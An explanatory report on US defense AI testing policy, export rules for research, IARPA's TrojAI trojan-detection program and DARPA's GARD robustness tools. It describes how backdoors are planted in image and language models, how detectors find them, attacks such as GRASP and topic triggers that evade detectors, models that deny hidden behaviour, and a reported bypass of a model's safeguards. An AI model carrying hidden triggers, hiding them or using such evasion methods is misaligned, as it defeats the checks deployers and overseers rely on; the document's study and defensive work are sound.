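In December 2021, acting director Raymond O'Toole announced that the next report would have a second unclassified edition, marked CUI, for Congress and government staff. He wanted to give them details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands" (Air Force Times, *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public*, 2023). According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021), O'Toole said the Pentagon's lawyers thought the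 CUI edition alone would satisfy the law, and he regarded the public edition as more than the law required.

The two editions appeared in January 2022. The office had removed information on 22 programs from the public edition, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Dan Grazier of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called the CUI label a "pseudo classification" and argued that the law provided only for a classified report and an unclassified one.

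A more specific objection was that the military services chose the deletions. In a letter, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) quoted an earlier statement from the test office, DOT&E, that the decision about what counts as CUI "ultimately rests with the services". The Army, Navy and Air Force buy the weapons that DOT&E tests, so they were deciding which failures of their own weapons the public could read about.

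POGO then obtained the CUI edition and published it. The public version had omitted, among other details, the F-35 fighter's average availability rate of 61%, which Inside Defense reported was below the Pentagon's own modest goal. An enemy planner could use that number, though a fleet-wide average would hardly be decisive. A reporter who closely read the F-35 section for Breaking Defense (2022) found little that would surprise people who followed the program. For that aircraft at least, the CUI label seems to have hidden poor performance more than secrets, but one section can't show whether the deletions for the other programs were justified.

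The office dropped the split a year later. Its new director, Nickolas Guertin, still defended the CUI edition as a way to tell Congress and Pentagon staff more, but after consulting Congress he issued a single public report. He said it met "both the spirit and letter" of the law, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023). The public report described F-35 software that was immature and insufficiently tested, and combat goggles that made most of the soldiers who tried them feel ill.

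DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the latest edition, went to Congress in March 2026. In the chapter on test resources, the office writes that the test workforce needs expertise in software integration and data analytics to collect and analyze enough data to quantify the "performance and risk of AI-enabled systems". The office plans to study gaps in expertise after recent staff cuts. It also calls for simulated test ranges for autonomous systems, where testers could run the real software or hardware under realistic conditions.

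The same edition lists as complete a report that the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested on "Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability". The entry gives only the title and status, so a civilian researcher can learn from it that the Pentagon has studied how to test whether AI systems survive attack, but not what the study found.

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. An official told the magazine that the reports had moved to a secure site for authorized staff. But POGO found that the files were still on the public website on August 17 for anyone who knew their addresses, and posted its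 own copies.

The Pentagon's concern has some basis, since officials may classify compilations for the same reason. But here it withdrew 25 years of reports at once, long after anyone interested could have copied them.

POGO argues that the removal appears to be illegal. One statute requires an edition of the annual report that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls", and another requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross relied on the first statute in an August letter of protest (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The official who spoke to Responsible Statecraft did not clarify whether future reports would be public.

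### What counts as an export

Two sets of export rules cover military and sensitive technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to weapons and other "defense articles" on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply mainly to civilian and dual-use products, such as advanced chips, but also to some less sensitive military items.

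Both treat knowledge as something a person can export without shipping anything. Their definitions are similar, but the differences matter for universities.

| Concept | ITAR | EAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled information | "Technical data": information required to design, develop, produce, operate, repair, test or modify a defense article, and software directly related to one | "Technology": information necessary to develop, produce or use an item |
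| Deemed export | Releasing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States |
| Published information | Information in the "public domain", for example through libraries, subscriptions, open conferences in the United States or a release that the responsible agency has approved | Information available to the public with no restrictions on further sharing, including on open websites |
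| Fundamental research | Basic and applied research at US universities whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share | Research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, at any kind of institution |

Green card holders are not "foreign persons." Under the ITAR, a deemed export to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Under the EAR, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. A student who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Chinese and Canadian under the ITAR.

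In 2008, a federal jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of illegally exporting technical data from an Air Force project on plasma devices for controlling drones. Part of the case was that he had let two graduate students in Tennessee, one from China and one from Iran, access the data. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

A published paper normally falls outside both sets of rules because neither controls public information. The exclusions for fundamental research also apply before publication, so a team that is free to publish can discuss its results with foreign students and colleagues while the work is still under way. If researchers intend to make a manuscript, data set or algorithm public, the EAR expressly allow them to send it to co-authors and reviewers at home or abroad.

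Under the ITAR, university research loses the exclusion for fundamental research if the researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government pays for it and attaches specific controls on access and release. Under the EAR, it loses the exclusion if they accept restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A team whose contract requires DARPA's approval before publication may therefore also have to check whether a foreign student may read a draft that DARPA has not yet approved.

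A result that loses the exclusion may still not need a license. A finding about a public image model probably isn't technical data, since it isn't required to build or operate any weapon, and the EAR require no license for most ordinary technology going to most countries. The risk is much greater for unpublished work on a military system, where the model's weights, the sensor's specifications and the test procedure could all be technical data. It is less clear whether a failure rate alone would count, because someone might not need it to build, operate or test the system.

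The exclusions also cover the results of fundamental research, but not necessarily its inputs. The EAR state explicitly that information and software don't become exempt merely because a fundamental research project uses them. If the Pentagon lends a university a controlled model, the model remains controlled. A researcher also can't remove ITAR controls from data by posting it online, because the State Department's position is that releasing the data requires prior authorization.

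### Model weights and the June 2026 directive

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule did not cover models whose developers had published their weights. That May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

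By the end of June 2026, the administration's policy was not to enforce the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so no general licensing requirement for weights was in operation. The older rules still applied. The weights of a drone's target classifier, for example, could be controlled under the ITAR as software directly related to a weapon, even without an AI-specific rule.

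On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

A finding about AI robustness prompted the order. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and Amazon had reported a way around them, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). The government feared that users could reach Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the methods for bypassing the safeguards were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. AP reported that more than 100 security experts and executives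 asked the administration to withdraw the order. They wrote that the models were good at such work but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed them.

Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the EAR allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The department had often sent similar letters to chip companies, but usually about particular customers.

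Mayer Brown's lawyers considered several parts of the order new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The order also treated remote use of the model as an export, although the department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had concluded that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers doubted it already had that power. The lawyers accepted, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

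On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* summarizes a Financial Times report that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks in Fable. A customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, but the controls ended while the suit was pending, before any court had ruled on the department's broad reading of its powers.

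The fundamental research exclusion would probably have done little to help a foreign safety researcher during those 18 days. She could have published what she already knew about Fable, but she needed access to the model to learn more, and under the department's theory the model was a controlled input. The episode also gives companies a reason to hesitate before reporting a weakness to the government, since officials might respond by shutting down the product.

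### An invented example

The following example applies real rules to an invented case. A university team with a DARPA award studies a detector meant to find trojans in image classifiers.

A university team plants trojans in a public classifier and tests a detector on it. The detector finds small-patch triggers but misses those that change the whole image, such as a light haze. DARPA decided before making the award that the project was fundamental research, and the team uses only public data and works on campus, so the result is not controlled technical information and both sets of export rules exclude it. The team decides for itself whether to publish the paper, the code and the test models.

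**A model trained on military sensor images.** DARPA's program manager now offers the team a classifier trained on infrared images from a military drone. The detector misses haze triggers in this model too. Several people now have a say:

- DARPA decides whether the new work is still fundamental. It probably isn't, because the result would reveal how a military system performs.
- The controlling office decides who may receive the report. It treats the result as controlled technical information and chooses Statement D, which limits the report to the Pentagon and its US contractors.
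- The university's export office makes the first judgment about whether the model and images fall under the ITAR or the EAR. If the answer is unclear, it can ask the State Department for a formal ruling.
- DARPA and the contracting officer decide whether the team may publish anything from this part of the project.

The university must also have a computer that meets the NIST requirements before it accepts the model. It should ask for a separate award or task so that the new restrictions do not apply to its work on public models.

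The team can still publish its original paper, which already warns other researchers that the detector misses haze. The team is not allowed to add that the same thing happened with the drone's classifier.

A doctoral student from India, in the United States on a student visa, joins the team. She can work on every part of the public-model study without approval from outside the university, because sharing fundamental research with her is not a controlled export.

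By contrast, letting her examine the drone model's weights or images would be a deemed export if they are controlled. The State Department decides whether to license her access if the ITAR apply, and the Commerce Department decides if the EAR apply. Under the EAR, she may not need a license for some technology. DARPA must also agree, because an export license does not override the contract or the limits on who may receive CUI. If she were a Chinese citizen, she would be very unlikely to get an ITAR license, because the State Department's policy is to deny them for China.

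Even with every approval, her supervisor might sensibly keep her off the drone model. A doctoral thesis is normally a public document, and she could find out in her final year that she needs DARPA's permission to publish the chapter with her best result.

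## TrojAI: an intelligence program that published its data and results

The university team in that example could publish its first study because it used a public classifier and public data. IARPA's program on trojans, TrojAI, worked on the same basis at a much larger scale. It paid researchers to search for hidden triggers in models that its own testers had made for the purpose, largely from public material such as street photographs and known malware samples. A detector's failure on one of these models did not expose any working intelligence system, so IARPA could publish models and scores while the research was still under way.

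### From street signs to language models

According to IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, the agency met prospective bidders on February 26, 2019, and issued its call for proposals on May 2. Work began in 2020 under four lead contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Groups at Purdue, Indiana University, UC San Diego and several other universities joined their teams. NIST ran the tests with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

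At first the only task was detection, which required a team's software to examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contained a trojan. IARPA concentrated on finished models because organizations often get theirs from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data. In 2022, according to the final report by Reese and colleagues, dated January 23, 2026, IARPA extended the program to more kinds of model and to the removal of trojans. Removal was useful because it was often impractical to discard an expensive model every time a detector flagged one.

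The field moved quickly during those years. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in the same month as the bidders' meeting. TrojAI's teams could not start work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023. Their first challenge on such models came in April 2024, a year after GPT-4. Most of the program's evidence therefore concerns smaller, specialized models, and even the largest model it studied had only 9 billion parameters.

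### How a challenge round worked

NIST and its partners began each round by training models, about half of them with trojans. For an early image round, they pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, put a colored polygon on some of the signs and gave those pictures the wrong label. A model trained on the mixture classified signs correctly unless they had the polygon. The testers often also put polygons on other kinds of sign but left those labels correct, so that the model would learn to respond only to the intended combination of sign and polygon.

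Later triggers were harder to find. Some worked only in one color or in one part of the picture, and others were filters over the whole image, such as a sepia tone. In one object-detection example, a patch made the model miss one zebra but still mark the rest of the herd. In a simple game, an agent that normally avoided lava walked into it after five lava squares appeared in the shape of a cross.

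A detection round then went through these steps:

1. NIST published a training set of models with the answers, so that anyone could build and tune a detector.
2. A team packaged its detector in a container, a single file that holds a program and the software it needs, and shared the file with NIST through Google Drive.
3. NIST ran the detector on a sequestered test set, which no team had seen, inside a virtual machine with no network connection.
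4. NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard. The team could try again roughly every 12 hours.
5. NIST used a third group of models, the holdout set, to check whether a high-scoring detector had merely adapted to the test set.

Teams without IARPA funding could enter the competition. ExecutiveGov's *NIST IARPA Host Challenge to Detect Trojan Attacks Against AI Systems* (2023) described it as open to anyone who could build a detector. Each team had to name a contact at its institution because NIST was running unfamiliar code on government machines.

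NIST's main score was at first cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, and teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities to avoid the penalty. NIST later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An Indiana detector in the August 2020 round had an AUC of 0.71, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have received for answering "50%" every time.

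### Why NIST kept back more than half of the models

The testers built 19,264 models in 27 data sets. The entries in Reese and colleagues' table add up to 8,770 models for training and 10,494 for the test and holdout sets. Although the program was committed to openness, it withheld the test and holdout models, about 54% of the total, from the people it was testing.

The main reason was overfitting, which happens when a detector learns the peculiarities of the models its makers tuned it on and does worse on new ones. Secret answers alone don't prevent this. A team that can submit twice a day can change a setting, resubmit, and keep the change if the score rises. After enough attempts, the score improves even if the detector is no better at finding trojans. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent". The holdout set was meant to detect this overfitting, and NIST also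 ran test submissions on the published training models to measure the gap between training and test scores.

Two object-detection rounds show that a method can score well on one group of models and poorly on the next. The August 2022 round used two model designs and a single data set, while the February 2023 round had more variety in both. One method that learned from the weights of sample models scored 0.96 on the first round and 0.52 on the second, barely better than guessing. Another team's detector scored 0.93 on the second round, so the trojans in that round were detectable.

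NIST also worried about researchers helping their software during testing. If it had sent the test models to the teams, researchers could have worked out the answers by hand. IARPA wanted software that an agency could run on a purchased model without help from the software's inventor. Researchers who studied the test models might also have learned what kinds of trigger to expect.

This secrecy made the published scores more trustworthy, which is not the purpose of a distribution statement or a CUI label. It applied equally to the program's own contractors and to outsiders. NIST also published fewer training models over time. The first image round came with 1,000, the April 2024 language round with 12, and a later round on removing trojans from language models with two. An agency checking a new kind of model would probably not have a thousand labeled examples.

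### Weight analysis

Planting a trojan changes a model's weights. Weight analysis looks for traces of the change without running the model at all. Typically, a team would:

1. Collect many models that it knows to be clean or trojaned.
2. Calculate summary figures for each layer of each model, such as the largest and smallest weight, the average and the spread, along with more technical measures of the structure of the weights.
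3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these figures.
4. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a trojan.

One team skipped the summary figures and used the weights themselves. If T is the list of a model's weights, its detector learned a matching list of coefficients w and a constant b, and then calculated

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

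where p is the estimated probability of a trojan. A large positive coefficient means that a high value of that weight counts as evidence of one. Models can have millions of weights, so the team kept only the 1,000 that best separated the clean examples from the trojaned ones.

The UC San Diego group gave an intuitive explanation of why traces exist. If a trigger makes a model read any sign as a speed limit, the "speed limit" output must respond to a much wider range of evidence than the other outputs do. In many common designs, this leaves it with unusually large positive weights. The group added up the weights leading to each output and applied a standard statistical test for a single outlier. The method works only for triggers that affect every class.

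Weight analysis is fast. The International Computer Science Institute's version took about ten minutes to score all the models in a round on PDF malware, and it reached an AUC of 0.99. But the method has three serious weaknesses. It needs labeled examples that resemble the suspect model. It does worse on large models, where an attacker can spread the change over many weights. And it produces only a probability, so an agency that rejects a vendor's model on this basis can't show the vendor the trigger.

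An attacker can also shuffle a model's neurons without changing what the model does, which moves the weights that reveal tampering to new positions. The team that used raw weights had the same problem with models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose models started from random weights. On models that classified German traffic signs, its method scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, but sorting the weights by size before the analysis raised the score to 0.90. On one type of model from NIST's September 2022 image round, sorting instead lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because those models had started from the same public network and the positions of their weights still carried information. The team needed another organization's test set to see how much its method depended on that common starting point.

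### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from the model's behavior and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the search goes roughly like this:

1. Take some clean pictures and choose a class that an attacker might have targeted.
2. Lay a patch over each picture and measure how strongly the model now favors that class.
3. Calculate how the model's output would change with each pixel of the patch, and adjust the patch so that it becomes smaller and more effective.
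4. Repeat the search for the other classes. If an unusually small patch can send most pictures to one class, the model is suspect, and the patch is an approximation of the trigger.

The altered picture is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p, where x is the clean picture, p is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask with a value near 1 where the patch covers the picture and near 0 elsewhere. The search looks for the smallest mask that makes the model assign x′ to the target class.

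Searching every class is slow, and much of the program's progress came from cutting unnecessary searches. The Purdue group's K-Arm method allocated computation among the classes according to how quickly each patch was shrinking, which cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known earlier methods. Object detectors were even harder to scan because one picture can contain many objects and possible targets. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round where NIST allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds because it quickly dropped the less promising targets.

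Searching for triggers in text posed a different problem because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. The Purdue group treated the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of every entry in the model's vocabulary, which had about 30,500 entries in a common model of the time. Their method adjusted the weights smoothly and gradually forced the mixture toward a single entry.

The table compares the best AUC that Reese and colleagues give for each approach in seven rounds.

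| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detectors, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
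| Large language models, April 2024 | Not given | 1.00 |

The right-hand column includes SRI's method for game-playing agents, even though that method measures how each observation affects the agent's choices and does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger. Neither approach was best in every case, and both did poorly on botnet traffic. Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models grew. They also found that adapting a technique to a new kind of model took substantial work, so an agency couldn't buy one detector and use it for everything.

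### The perfect score on language models

The score of 1.00 on large language models is weaker evidence of the program's success than it appears, because the test set had only 12 models with an easy type of trojan. The testers had trained the trojaned models to answer a fixed phrase with another fixed phrase. Because of this training, a model that produced the first word of such a sequence would often complete the rest. Given "mercury", for example, one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

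Purdue's winning detector, BAIT, exploited this tendency by looking for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It tried each entry in the vocabulary as the first word of a reply and checked whether the model then continued with near certainty, whatever the prompt. A long continuation of this kind suggested a planted sentence. SRI also reached 1.00 in this round, with a method that looked for unusually strong memorization.

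The Purdue group tested BAIT more widely, on 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models that the group had altered through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the other methods. This is good evidence that BAIT can find fixed answers, but much weaker evidence that it can find a trojan that changes the general character of a model's replies. The *Sleeper Agents* model that wrote vulnerable code, for instance, had no single sentence for BAIT to find.

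NIST's testers changed their trojans for the next language round. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model now answered the user's question correctly and then went on to advertise an invented product. It could write new advertisements to suit the question. Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results for 17 rounds in which the methods performed acceptably, and this round is not among them. They conclude that large language models "represent a security crisis" and that the range of possible inputs and subtle triggers makes traditional detection methods obsolete.

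### Natural trojans and false alarms

The accidental shortcuts that Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans made it harder to build trojan detectors. Trigger inversion finds a small patch that changes a model's output, but such patches also exist for models that nobody has attacked. The Purdue group reports that patches on ordinary object-detection models could succeed more than half the time. Its software's reconstructions of some real triggers succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone couldn't distinguish real triggers from natural ones.

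Purdue's Ex-Ray method tried to tell them apart by comparing features. Suppose a patch makes a model classify a truck as a bus. If the patch changes the same internal features that normally distinguish buses from trucks, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. If it changes unrelated features instead, someone probably planted it. The check improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41% and another's by 25%.

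NIST's testers tried to reduce the problem by making their models as accurate as they could and training them to resist manipulated inputs, so that a planted trigger would stand out. False alarms still remained a major issue throughout the program. This training also makes the scores harder to apply elsewhere, because many models in everyday use haven't had it, and a detector may well raise more false alarms on them than it did on NIST's.

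Whether a natural trojan, a shortcut the model learned without anyone planting it, counts as a false alarm depends on why someone is checking the model. An intelligence officer who suspects a vendor of sabotage needs to know whether someone planted the behavior. A company about to release a model has reason to fix a shortcut whatever its origin, because a user or an attacker could find it.

### Removing a trojan without ruining the model

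The removal rounds used a score called fidelity, which rewards a team for disabling the trigger and penalizes it for damaging the model:

Fidelity = (reduction in the trigger's success rate ÷ original success rate) × (accuracy afterward ÷ original accuracy)

If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 90% to 30% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, the repair's fidelity is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.63. For a clean model, which has no trigger to disable, NIST set the first factor to 1.

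SRI did well on image classifiers. Its software compared the model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrected the activity when it looked wrong. Triggers then worked about 7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at 96% or more. Reese and colleagues give the fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for simply pruning weights. However, SRI had trained its correction software on trojaned sign classifiers from an earlier round, which gave SRI a good idea of what to look for.

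Peraton and Indiana used a more drastic method, SEAM, which doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. They retrained the suspect model on clean data with random labels until it forgot both its normal task and the trojan, then retaught it the normal task with a small set of correctly labeled examples.

Language models were hard to repair. In a leaderboard snapshot from the October 2024 removal round, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked in its models 66% of the time. Another entry cut that to about 41%, but its models then answered only 25% of the questions correctly on a four-choice general knowledge test, the score expected from guessing.

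Even 0.52 is a modest result. The averages in the snapshot imply that 12 of the 21 test models were trojaned and nine were clean. If the final score is a simple average over the models, a team that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, from full marks on the nine clean ones. NIST's own example entry scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

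### What IARPA and NIST released

The public record of the program is unusually full:

- **Models.** NIST published the training sets, which contain 8,770 models by the count above. A further collection of 28,235 leftover models takes up 1.2 terabytes.
- **Code.** NIST released its testing software and an example detector to help teams package their own. Several teams released the code for their detectors too.
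- **Scores.** The leaderboard displayed the results of individual submissions as well as each team's best, and kept an archive of older rounds.
- **Papers and the final report.** The teams published what Reese and colleagues describe as a large number of papers, and the final report includes a list of them.

The federal data catalog's entry for the leftover models, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, warns that users should not consider them high quality. Some were extras, but others had failed NIST's requirements for accuracy or for how reliably the trigger worked. NIST released metadata with each model for researchers to check before using it.

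Copyright still put a few limits on reuse. The final report's section on editing a model's weights carries a Carnegie Mellon copyright notice that licenses it to the public for noncommercial use only, so a company that sells model audits would need permission to reuse it commercially.

The program published attacks as well as defenses. Trigger inversion works partly because a trojaned model's answers change only gradually as an input near the trigger changes, so a search can follow those changes toward the trigger. Researchers on the program devised GRASP, a way to plant trojans without this gradual change, and showed that it evaded detectors that use trigger inversion. Grimes and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute showed that an attacker could use a topic such as computer science as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

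Both findings resemble the invented team's discovery that its detector misses a class of trojans, and publishing them carried the same risk of helping attackers. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP as an advance in understanding why trigger inversion works and how to improve it.

### Whether openness led to use

Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI's data sets have become "a standard in AI safety research" and have helped researchers around the world develop new methods. But they also write that they had "hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved".

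The clearest evidence that the data was used comes from the program's own teams. The Purdue group tested one text detector on 3,839 models, all or nearly all of them from TrojAI rounds, another on 1,584, and ODSCAN on 594. Few laboratories could have trained that many models for a single paper. But IARPA was paying these researchers to work on its challenges, so they would have had access to the training sets even if NIST had never published them.

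Participation by outsiders is a better test of the open leaderboard. The snapshot of the language-model removal round has seven entries, at least five of them from funded teams or NIST. This was one late and difficult round, so it can't represent the whole program. But entering any round took work that academic researchers seldom have to do. Reese and colleagues note that research code often assumes its author will supervise it, whereas NIST needed software that ran unattended. Funded teams had contracts that covered the extra engineering. A doctoral student could publish sooner by downloading the training set and skipping the leaderboard, and NIST would have had no way to count that as participation.

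The timing probably limited interest too. Many civilian safety researchers turned to language models after 2022, but TrojAI's first round on large language models came in 2024 and used fixed phrases as triggers. AuditBench used its own specially trained test models. TrojAI's models could hardly have served instead, because AuditBench needed models that would deny their hidden behavior when asked.

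NIST's testing method may be easier to reuse than its models. Because AuditBench's models are all public, researchers can tune an auditing tool to them. A neutral tester could check whether a new tool works more generally by running it on similar models withheld from researchers. Someone would have to pay for the machines and staff, as IARPA did for NIST.

It is much harder to tell whether intelligence agencies use TrojAI's detectors. IARPA says the program aims to produce software that can quickly and accurately detect trojans before an agency deploys a model. Its program page lists the contractors and testers, but doesn't identify any agency that has adopted a detector or describe any case in which a detector stopped a deployment.

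Reese and colleagues describe one application outside the challenge rounds, in which researchers ran TrojAI detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. This is only modest reassurance, because the same methods often struggled with large models and unfamiliar triggers.

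## GARD: a DARPA program that released its testing tools

TrojAI's teams looked for tampering inside a model. Over much the same years, DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program dealt with attacks that fool an untampered model through its inputs. DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a human driver would still have recognized but that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. TrojAI's largest public product was its collection of models, while GARD's was software for running such attacks and measuring the damage.

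### The terms DARPA set

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, on February 12, 2019. The program was to run for 48 months in three phases, starting that December. Existing defenses tended to stop one attack but fail against the next. DARPA wanted a theory of what makes models vulnerable, defenses that would work against whole classes of attack, and a testbed for comparing those defenses.

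DARPA kept the people who built defenses apart from the people who tested them. It planned several awards for defenses and one for the testbed, and no organization could win both kinds. A government evaluator would design the test scenarios. Intel led one defense team with Georgia Tech. The University of Maryland received $3.1 million, according to *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, an announcement from UMIACS, the university's computing institute. Its team planned, in part, to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not get past its defenses.

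DARPA expected that fundamental research could meet the program's goals, and it did "not anticipate applying publication restrictions of any kind" to awards for such research. If it liked a proposal that was not fundamental research, it would either help the team reshape the work or require the team to accept restrictions.

The limits on subject matter made these terms easier to keep. DARPA excluded attacks on military systems and work with military data sets, so, as in TrojAI, no score could expose a working system. It also told teams to rely on published attacks rather than invent new ones. The program therefore added less to attackers' knowledge than it might have, but a defense that survives every published attack may still fail against one an adversary has kept secret.

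The main score compared three accuracy figures:

Defense figure of merit = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)

N is the model's accuracy when it is not under attack, P is its accuracy under attack without a defense, and M is its accuracy under attack with the new defense. A score of 1 means the defense restored all the accuracy lost to the attack, and 0 means it restored none. A second score divided the new defense's gain by the gain from an existing defense. For images, DARPA's goal for the first score rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last, and its goal for the second rose from 1.3 to 3.

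### What each release does

DARPA (2021) announced the public tools that December. Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, compared the approach to cryptography, where he said technology had improved because researchers let others "take a run at things". The release had four parts:

- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a library of ready-made attacks and defenses that programmers can apply to their own models. Besides manipulated inputs, it covers poisoned training data and attempts to copy a model. IBM's developers started it in 2018, before GARD, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, as VentureBeat reported.
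- **Armory** is a test platform that runs ART's attacks against a chosen model and defense under fixed conditions, so that other people can repeat the test.
- **APRICOT** is a set of photographs of printed patches that can fool software for detecting objects.
- **Google's Self-Study repository** contains defenses that Google's researchers know to be broken. Students practice by finding out why each one fails.

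Researchers often believe that a defense works against a range of attacks, then find that a slight variation defeats it. The exercises in the last item teach them to look for that variation before they publish.

Another weakness in the evidence is that most studies alter the digital image directly, while a real attacker may only be able to put an object in front of the camera. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) addresses this. The team at MITRE printed 60 patches, each meant to make one of three public detectors report an object that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches in public places with their phones, producing 1,011 pictures.

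Patches made for a detector called Faster R-CNN produced the intended false object 50% of the time when the researchers inserted them digitally, but only 17% of the time in the photographs. For another detector, RetinaNet, the rate fell from 39% to 3%. Some of the drop probably came from the patches' size, since they typically filled only about 2% of a photograph but considerably more of a digital test image.

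The volunteers took the photographs in the summer of 2019, before GARD's planned start. As with ART, DARPA was partly adopting and promoting existing work.

### One Armory evaluation, from model to score

Two Six Labs' *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed* explains how to operate Armory, and Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives results for Deep Speech 2, a model that turns speech into text. Together they show what a complete test involves:

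1. The tester chooses a configuration file, which specifies the model, the data, the attack and any defense.
2. A single command starts a container and loads the model.
3. The model transcribes 1,000 unaltered recordings and gets 10% of the words wrong.
4. An attack called Kenansville distorts the recordings. The tester has set a limit of 20 decibels, which keeps the power of the distortion to a hundredth of the power of the speech. The model now gets 27% of the words wrong.
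5. The tester repeats the test with a defense switched on. The error rate is 13% on unaltered recordings and 36% under attack.
6. Armory saves the results in an output folder and removes the container.

The defense made the model worse in both conditions. If accuracy is the share of words without an error, GARD's formula gives (0.64 − 0.73) ÷ (0.90 − 0.73), or about −0.53. The defense also raised the error rate from 46% to 53% under a different attack, tested on 100 recordings.

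A vendor of this defense might have reported only the attacks it stopped. Because Armory treats attacks and defenses as interchangeable parts, a skeptical buyer can swap in another attack and rerun the test. The published table also lists the version of Armory that produced it, which anyone checking the figures would need.

### A defense that held up, within limits

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) used GARD's money and some of its tools to test a defense against patches. A network first marks the pixels in each picture that look like part of a patch. A second step fills in the rest of the shape, because an attacker might have disguised some of the pixels. This step is guaranteed to cover the whole patch if the network's marking is accurate enough and the patch has one of the expected shapes and sizes. The software then blacks out the area and passes the picture to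 the detector.

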